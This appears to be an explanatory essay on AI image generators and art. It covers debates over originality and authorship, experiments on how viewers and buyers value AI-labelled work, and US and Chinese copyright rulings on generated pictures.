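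Image generators can make pictures that nobody has made before, but they can't record a real scene. A photographer who visits a lighthouse may come home with a picture of a crack in the lamp room that nobody had noticed, whereas a generator working from a prompt can only invent a plausible one. This rules generators out for reportage. It matters less for a book of stories, where the illustrator also invents things.

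Steyerl resists using more varied training pictures as a remedy, because it would require more low-paid labelling work and more data taken without permission. Steyerl's objection is to the industry, but Steyerl has used machine learning in films and installations, and told Bauman that what artists do with it is often very interesting.

### Mathematics and the missing judge

Models can go beyond their training data in at least one field. In 2026, AI programs solved open problems in mathematics, which had no known solutions to copy.

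A model can make thousands of failed attempts at a mathematical proof and keep the one that works, because a proof-checking program accepts any valid proof, however strange it looks. Another essay by Boden, the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), explains why art has no equivalent check. Some art programs change their own rules at random, and Boden says such transformations are relatively easy to produce. A person still has to choose the best results, because nobody can state aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to apply them. Those values also change over time and differ between cultures, and even fellow artists may not see the value of something radically new. In science, people can often state what they value clearly enough, and biochemists use the same technique to design molecules.

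Programs that score pictures, called reward models, learn from people's votes. A proof checker accepts a valid proof however unusual it is, but a reward model marks down an unusual picture if six in ten judges prefer a conventional one. The mathematics shows that a program that learned from existing work can still find something new and valuable. It doesn't show that an image generator will do so unaided, because the generator has no comparable way to tell a good departure from a bad one, though a person choosing among its pictures may be able to.

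### Chiang on choices

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) proposes, as a generalisation, that art results from a great many choices. A ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt involves about a hundred, so the program must fill in the rest. It can average other writers' choices, which gives bland work, or imitate one writer, which gives derivative work. The person who typed the prompt can't claim credit for choices the program borrowed, however beautiful the picture is.

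Patch mosaics show that a model can fill the gaps without averaging or imitating. But the generators' default choices lean towards the typical, as with the wooden tables and perched birds, so Chiang is roughly right about short prompts. Counting choices works less well as a test of art in general. Marcel Duchamp made *Fountain* in 1917 by choosing a urinal, signing it and submitting it to an exhibition, whereas a long tax return takes hundreds of decisions and is not art. Chiang's stronger point is that small choices matter as much as large ones, and that artistry lies in how they relate. In the lighthouse cover, for example, the idea of the hand works only if the fingers press on the glass convincingly.

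Chiang makes an exception for people who work at length, saying that someone who controlled a picture through tens of thousands of words of prompting could deserve to be called an artist. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, revising them repeatedly, to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. It is hard to measure how much Miller's selection alone contributed. Picking one picture from 5,000 gives about as much information as answering 12 yes-or-no questions, which can distinguish 4,096 possibilities. But it can also take 5,000 separate judgements of what is wrong with a picture. On the smaller count, most of Miller's control came from the detailed prompts and the revisions.

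Other heavy users work in a similar way. *The Prompt Artists* (Chang, Druga and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 161 users of image generators at an American technology company and interviewed 11 prominent ones, who had each made thousands of pictures. Some searched architecture blogs for words that would produce unusual results. One noticed that the generator drew mirror reflections wrongly and built several pictures around the fault. This comes close to Boden's idea of transforming a style, although the program produced the accident and the person only saw its value. Long sessions were uncommon, though, and only 20 per cent of those who gave a figure usually worked for an hour or more at a time.

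Chiang doubts that companies want to serve people like Miller, who couldn't get comparable results from later versions of DALL-E. Companies want pictures to be easy to make, but their tools now also let users supply sketches and reference photographs and make successive edits. The illustrator of the lighthouse cover made most of the important choices by drawing thumbnails, photographing a hand and repainting the fingers, rather than by writing prompts. Chiang's argument applies much less to that illustrator than to a client who types five words.

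Wong (2024) replied to Chiang within a week, arguing in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* that AI art is real but not revolutionary. A year later, Chiang moved some way towards a similar view of creative writing. In the Princeton Center for Digital Humanities interview *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he compared generative AI's potential in creative writing to that of scanography, a niche kind of art made with digital scanners.

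### The comparison with photography

Chang and colleagues cite Aaron Hertzmann, who compares generators to cameras, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who recalls how painters reacted to photography. Chiang accepts that photography probably didn't look like an art at first, because people saw only someone setting up a machine and starting it. They gradually discovered how many choices a photographer makes, but Chiang thinks a text prompt doesn't offer that many.

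Generating an image resembles photography in several respects. A photographer doesn't choose every leaf in a landscape, may take hundreds of exposures to get one good picture, and can get a competent result with very little effort. But a photographer who steps to the left knows roughly how the picture will change, while someone who adds a word to a prompt often doesn't. Khanuja and colleagues found viewpoint and framing especially hard to control in words. A photographer can also find something new by going somewhere new, because a camera records whatever is in front of it, whereas a generator fills in details from earlier pictures unless the user supplies a sketch or a photograph.

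Photography shows that a person can press a button and still be an artist. But most snapshots aren't art, so the comparison doesn't show that writing a short prompt makes someone an artist.

### The model, its user or its makers

Heydon argues that the user of a generator can never be the artist. If the generator has no agency, it is itself the artwork, and the people who built it are the artists. If it does have agency, it is the artist and the user is only a commissioner. The no-agency argument is too broad, because it would also credit a photographer's work to the camera manufacturer. A better test of who the artist is would be to replace one of the parties and see what changes.

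| What changes | Five-word lighthouse | Cover with the keeper's hand |
|---|---|---|
| A different person does the work | Much the same picture | Probably a different idea and composition |
| A different generator does the work | A different finish, probably still a tower | Different rain and glass, but the same idea |

By this test, the client who types five words contributed very little. Heydon's word "commissioner" is fair, since clients who brief an illustrator don't usually claim to have drawn the picture. The illustrator of the keeper's hand contributed most of what is distinctive.

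A model's makers can claim some credit for its house style, because they chose the training pictures and tuned the model, but they have a weaker claim to any single picture they didn't foresee. Harold Cohen had a stronger claim to the drawings made by his program AARON. Boden describes it as producing thousands of drawings in a certain style, and that style was Cohen's own work.

The hardest question is whether the model itself could be original. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, concludes that whether computers could "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer. She lists the usual objections, including that the creativity is really the programmer's and that a machine has no desires or values with which to judge its work. Someone who raises these objections can agree that the output looks creative and still deny the machine any credit. Chiang objects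 that a program has no intention to communicate. On this view, novelty isn't necessary, since people have said "I'm sorry" countless times and it still means something when a particular person says it sincerely. More novel output would therefore not change Chiang's mind, but a user with something to say might supply the intention that the program lacks.

People whose work was in the training data may also deserve credit. Chiang compares relying on a language model to handing in a five-page quotation as an essay, and says that rewording the quotation until nobody can find the source makes no real difference. The comparison fits the copied portrait of Lotz, where the credit belongs to the photographer, but it fits a patch mosaic less well because thousands of pictures may each have contributed a few pixels.

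Credit can be hard to settle even in mathematics, where a computer can check that a proof is correct but not whose idea it was. A finished picture doesn't show whose idea it was either, but an illustrator in a dispute could at least produce thumbnail sketches and reference photographs.

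## How viewers, buyers and copyright law value work made with AI

An illustrator's thumbnails may show who had an idea, but most people who see the finished cover never see the thumbnails. The cover's value to them can depend on how it looks, who made it and how, and how rare it is. A generator can imitate a linocut, a print made from a block that an artist carves and inks by hand. The two might look equally good on a wall, but nobody carved a block for the generated one, and the program can quickly make a hundred more like it.

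### The same work under two labels

Researchers isolate the effect of a work's stated origin by showing people identical works and changing only the label. In the first experiment in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023), 119 people rated 28 pictures on a seven-point scale. Each person saw half of them labelled as AI-made and half as human-made. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.18 points on average, by 0.30 for skill and by 0.45 for how expensive a picture seemed. More than 70 per cent of participants said they couldn't have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

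The researchers report this drop as d = 0.51, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Here d compares the average drop with how much it varied from person to person, so it mainly shows that people consistently gave lower ratings to pictures with the AI label. The drop itself was less than a fifth of a point. In a second experiment, 415 people each saw pictures that either all had an AI label or all had none. The penalties for skill and price remained, but those for colour and complexity were no longer reliable. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues suggest in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* that such differences in method may explain why earlier studies disagree.

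De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled many such experiments. The AI label had a small negative effect on how people perceived basic features such as colour (six studies) and on liking and emotion (27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on meaning, which includes judgements of creativity and intent (26 studies). The size of these effects varied a good deal between studies. According to Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, the bias was weaker among younger people and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. Many of the studies presented AI as an independent artist, which isn't how illustrators use it.

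Readers penalise AI writing in a similar way. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans with about 27,000 people. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings of the same text by 6.2 per cent on average. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports that Raj and colleagues could not reliably remove the penalty by, for example, giving the AI a name and a gender or describing its abilities. Readers were just as harsh when told that a person had used AI as a tool.

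For an illustrator who generates part of a picture, the evidence on paintings is more encouraging than that last result. In an experiment by Horton and colleagues with 527 people, a painting described as a collaboration scored below a human-made one and above an AI-made one. The description credited the program with "imagining and painting entirely of its own accord", so an illustrator who used a generator only for the rain might see a smaller drop in score.

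The penalty also depends on how people look at a picture. For *Where does the bias begin?* (2026), Wang, Cao and colleagues made all their pictures with Gemini 3 Pro Image and kept only those that people couldn't reliably identify as AI-made. The penalty was much smaller when viewers had to keep a four-digit number in mind, which left little attention for reflection. It also shrank when each picture came with a gallery-style caption of about 30 words.

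### Whether people can tell

Most pictures reach people without a reliable label, so viewers have to judge for themselves whether AI made them. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten tested its readers on art, asking which of 50 pictures a human had made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people and found that they got 60.6 per cent right on average, where guessing would give 50. The test left out AI pictures with obvious defects, which made it harder.

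Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) got a similar result in *Judging AI-generated paintings*. They showed 356 people six paintings, each beside an AI imitation, and people picked out the imitation 54.9 per cent of the time. On two of the six pairs, most people chose the human painting as the fake. Only the middle group by art education, those with some background, did better than chance. Practice may help with photographs. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, people identified AI-generated faces 48.2 per cent of the time, and 59 per cent after seeing examples of typical flaws, though better generators may remove those flaws.

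People also tend to think that the pictures they like best were made by humans. Chen and colleagues found that people called their own favourite human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while others called the same pictures human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. This was equally true of AI-made and human-made favourites. Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-made favourite, and 80 per cent of those thought a human had made it.

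People may like a picture more because they think a person made it, or liking it may lead them to assume a person made it. The blog asked for favourites last, so its data can't separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. For each extra point out of seven that a reader gave a poem for quality, the chance that they guessed "human" rose by 11.5 percentage points. That fits the second explanation, though readers could have begun to suspect who wrote a poem while reading it, before they rated it.

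Without labels, the penalty falls on work that looks AI-made. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4 per cent of all the reviews, compared with 35.1 per cent for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and 5.7 per cent for gardening books. Some cited evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" to mean generic or shallow. A human illustrator with a smooth, conventional style could attract the same complaint.

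### Effort, authenticity and comparison

One explanation for the label penalty is that people treat effort as a sign of quality. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* calls this a sensible rule of thumb, because careful work usually takes time, though it sometimes misleads. Two results fit this explanation. *Humans versus AI* describes an experiment in which the bias against AI art shrank after people watched videos of robots physically making it. In Lim, Lee and colleagues' *Human-made vs. AI-generated* (2026), which had 618 viewers, an AI label on short videos made viewers think less effort had gone into them.

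Effort probably explains only part of the penalty. Across the writing experiments, perceived authenticity accounted for more of it than anything else Raj and colleagues measured. The evidence for both explanations comes largely from what people said after seeing the label, and someone who already dislikes a story may well say that it took little effort.

A "human-made" label has less effect than an AI label. Lim and colleagues found that viewers didn't think videos with the label took more effort than unlabelled ones, presumably because they already assumed a person had made the unlabelled videos. The label may have more effect when labelled AI work is nearby. Horton and colleagues showed 789 people two paintings in a row and varied the labels. The table gives the average answers about the second painting, which was always the same picture.

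| Labels | Creativity rating | Estimated price | Estimated hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both human-made | 4.62 | $148 | 36 |
| First AI-made, second human-made | 4.85 | $153 | 33 |
| First human-made, second AI-made | 4.24 | $112 | 18 |

People rated a painting labelled as human-made as more creative when they saw it after one labelled as AI-made, but they didn't reliably rate it as more valuable. In a repeat of the comparison with 709 people and more pictures, the estimated price rose from $133 to $168, but the estimates varied so much that the increase could have been chance.

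### What buyers do with their own money

*Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 70 people, mostly students, and 72.9 per cent said they would pay more for human-made work, though they didn't have to spend any money. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) asked people to spend their own earnings, in experiments involving 1,025 people and more than 1,600 simple computer games. Human designers, including 180 people with creative jobs, improved a basic game by giving instructions to an AI coding program. For other games, a language model wrote the instructions after a single request and couldn't test the result.

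In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game instead of the basic one, and 37 cents for a human-designed game. The professionals' games also earned less than the AI's. Telling buyers who had designed each game made no detectable difference, as the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when they didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. Buyers paid no more for a human-designed game when told that the money would go to its designer.

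This is the best evidence that people who say they prefer human work may not act on that preference when they buy, but it doesn't settle what would happen with illustration. The label on the human games told buyers that the designer had "worked with an AI", and readers in the writing experiments gave no credit for that kind of involvement either. Buyers couldn't choose a game made entirely without AI, whereas a client can hire an illustrator who draws by hand. The games were also played for about a minute and cost at most a dollar, so buyers had little reason to care how they were made.

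Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran a detection program over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels, none of which disclosed whether they contained AI text, and matched them to Amazon sales. Novels in which the program attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI made up 20 per cent of titles but 12.1 per cent of sales, so they sold about half as many copies per title as novels with no detected AI text. Their share of sales still rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. Since readers had no label to react to, the lower sales per title must have other causes, such as weaker writing or less promotion.

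Goldberg and Lam studied a stock-image site that required sellers to label AI images, and total sales still rose in the markets open to AI. This is the closest thing to sales evidence for pictures, but it covers cheap stock images, where the artist's identity matters least.

### Selling handwork and banning AI

Illustration agents say that demand for visible handwork is growing. *The Market for Imperfection* reports that at the end of 2025 London's Central Illustration Agency signed a Japanese woodblock printmaker and IllustrationX signed the linocut artist Emily Robertson. Spotify used hand-drawn illustration in its yearly round-up for listeners. These are anecdotes, and the article gives no sales figures. Agents also have an interest in saying that clients want what they sell. Signing a printmaker takes an agency some time and money, so it is slightly better evidence than a quotation. Unlike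 a generator, a linocut artist can produce numbered prints to sell alongside a licence to the image.

Some clients forbid AI in finished work. In December 2023 Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, told its artists not to use AI generators for final products. Within weeks it had to admit that a marketing picture from an outside supplier contained AI-made parts. A client who wants human-made work has to trust the supplier or ask for sketches, because it can't reliably tell from the picture alone whether AI was used.

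Publishers and galleries had similar disputes in 2026. Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that AI had written most of it. In August, *Is AI destroying the art and magic of children's books?* (Foley, 2026) described parents struggling to avoid AI-made picture books, and *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* (May, 2026) reported that a Belfast gallery's decision to show AI-generated art had divided creative workers. These cases show that some people care a great deal whether AI made a work, but they don't show how many buyers do.

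### What American copyright protects

US copyright protects only work authored by a human. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users of current AI tools enough control over the output to count as its authors, because the model determines how the instructions are carried out. Rewriting the prompt many times doesn't change this, according to the Office, which compared it to rolling the dice again. Jason Allen said he had used at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Office refused to register it without a disclaimer for the AI-generated parts, and Allen sued.

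The US Copyright Office protects what a person creatively adds to AI-generated work. This can be their own drawing if it remains visible in the generated picture, a creative arrangement of generated material, or sufficiently creative changes made afterwards. In January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had repeatedly selected and regenerated parts of the image. The registration covers the selection and arrangement but not the individual generated pieces.

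By these rules, the client who typed "a lighthouse in a storm" owns no copyright in the white tower. The illustrator of the keeper's hand could probably claim the repainted fingers, and also the composition if the pencil sketch is still recognisable, but anyone could copy the generated rain.

The main court ruling on AI authorship is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named a program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. In March 2025 a US federal appeals court held that an author must be human. The judges pointed out that the Copyright Act ties the length of protection to the author's life and lets heirs inherit rights, neither of which makes sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026, which left the ruling in place. Because Thaler had claimed no human author, the court didn't decide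 how much a person must contribute when using a generator, which is the question that matters to illustrators.

Chinese courts have been more willing to protect pictures made by prompting. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a user named Li held copyright in a Stable Diffusion picture of a young woman, because Li's choice of prompts and settings reflected personal aesthetic judgement. A blogger who had used the picture without permission had to apologise and pay 500 yuan. But in 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim over a Midjourney picture of a butterfly-shaped chair, partly because the designer couldn't produce records of how the picture was made.

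### What weak protection does to a commission

A client who buys an illustrator's drawing can stop others from copying it if the contract grants that right, but in the United States a client with a purely generated picture usually can't. How much that matters depends on what the picture is for. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival will copy a cartoon whale, and that copying would cost the client £20,000 in lost toy sales. Protection that prevented the whole loss would be worth about £1,000, which could pay for a good part of a commission. If the whale appears once beside a magazine article and a copy would cost the client £200, protection at the same risk would be worth £10.

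Weak copyright in AI-generated pictures gives clients a reason to hire people for characters, book series and packaging, but little reason to hire them for pictures that will be used only once. It also encourages a cheaper compromise, where clients generate a picture and pay an illustrator to rework it. The client would own the copyright only in the illustrator's contribution, but a rival might not know which parts were safe to copy. Trademark law can protect a logo whether a person or AI drew it, so hiring a person has less of an advantage there.

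### Prejudice or part of the value

De Rooij suggests that resistance to AI art may be temporary, like the early hostility to photography. The penalty is weaker among younger people, which supports this, but the evidence compares people of different ages at one time. The young may become more particular as they age or as AI pictures become more common. The penalty persisted throughout the writing experiments, which ran from March 2023 to June 2024, though that is a short time for attitudes to change.

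The penalty for an AI label is a bias only if identical pictures deserve identical marks, and that depends on what viewers are asked to judge. The label is irrelevant to how bright a picture is, so a lower mark for brightness is a mistake, but it is evidence of how much skill or intention the picture shows. De Rooij found a larger penalty for meaning than for basic perception, which suggests that much of the effect could be reasonable inference and some of it prejudice. Wang and colleagues add that some people mark AI art down for ethical reasons, such as the use of artists' work without consent. Those objections could persist even after people become familiar with the technology.

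An image's origin also matters more for some purposes than others. A parent has good reason not to swap their child's wobbly drawing of a lighthouse for a better one from a generator. Someone who needs a patch of wet brick for the background of an advertisement has no comparable reason to care who painted it. Most commissioned illustration falls between the two. Readers may care who drew the picture book they read to their children every night but never wonder who drew the map in their guidebook.
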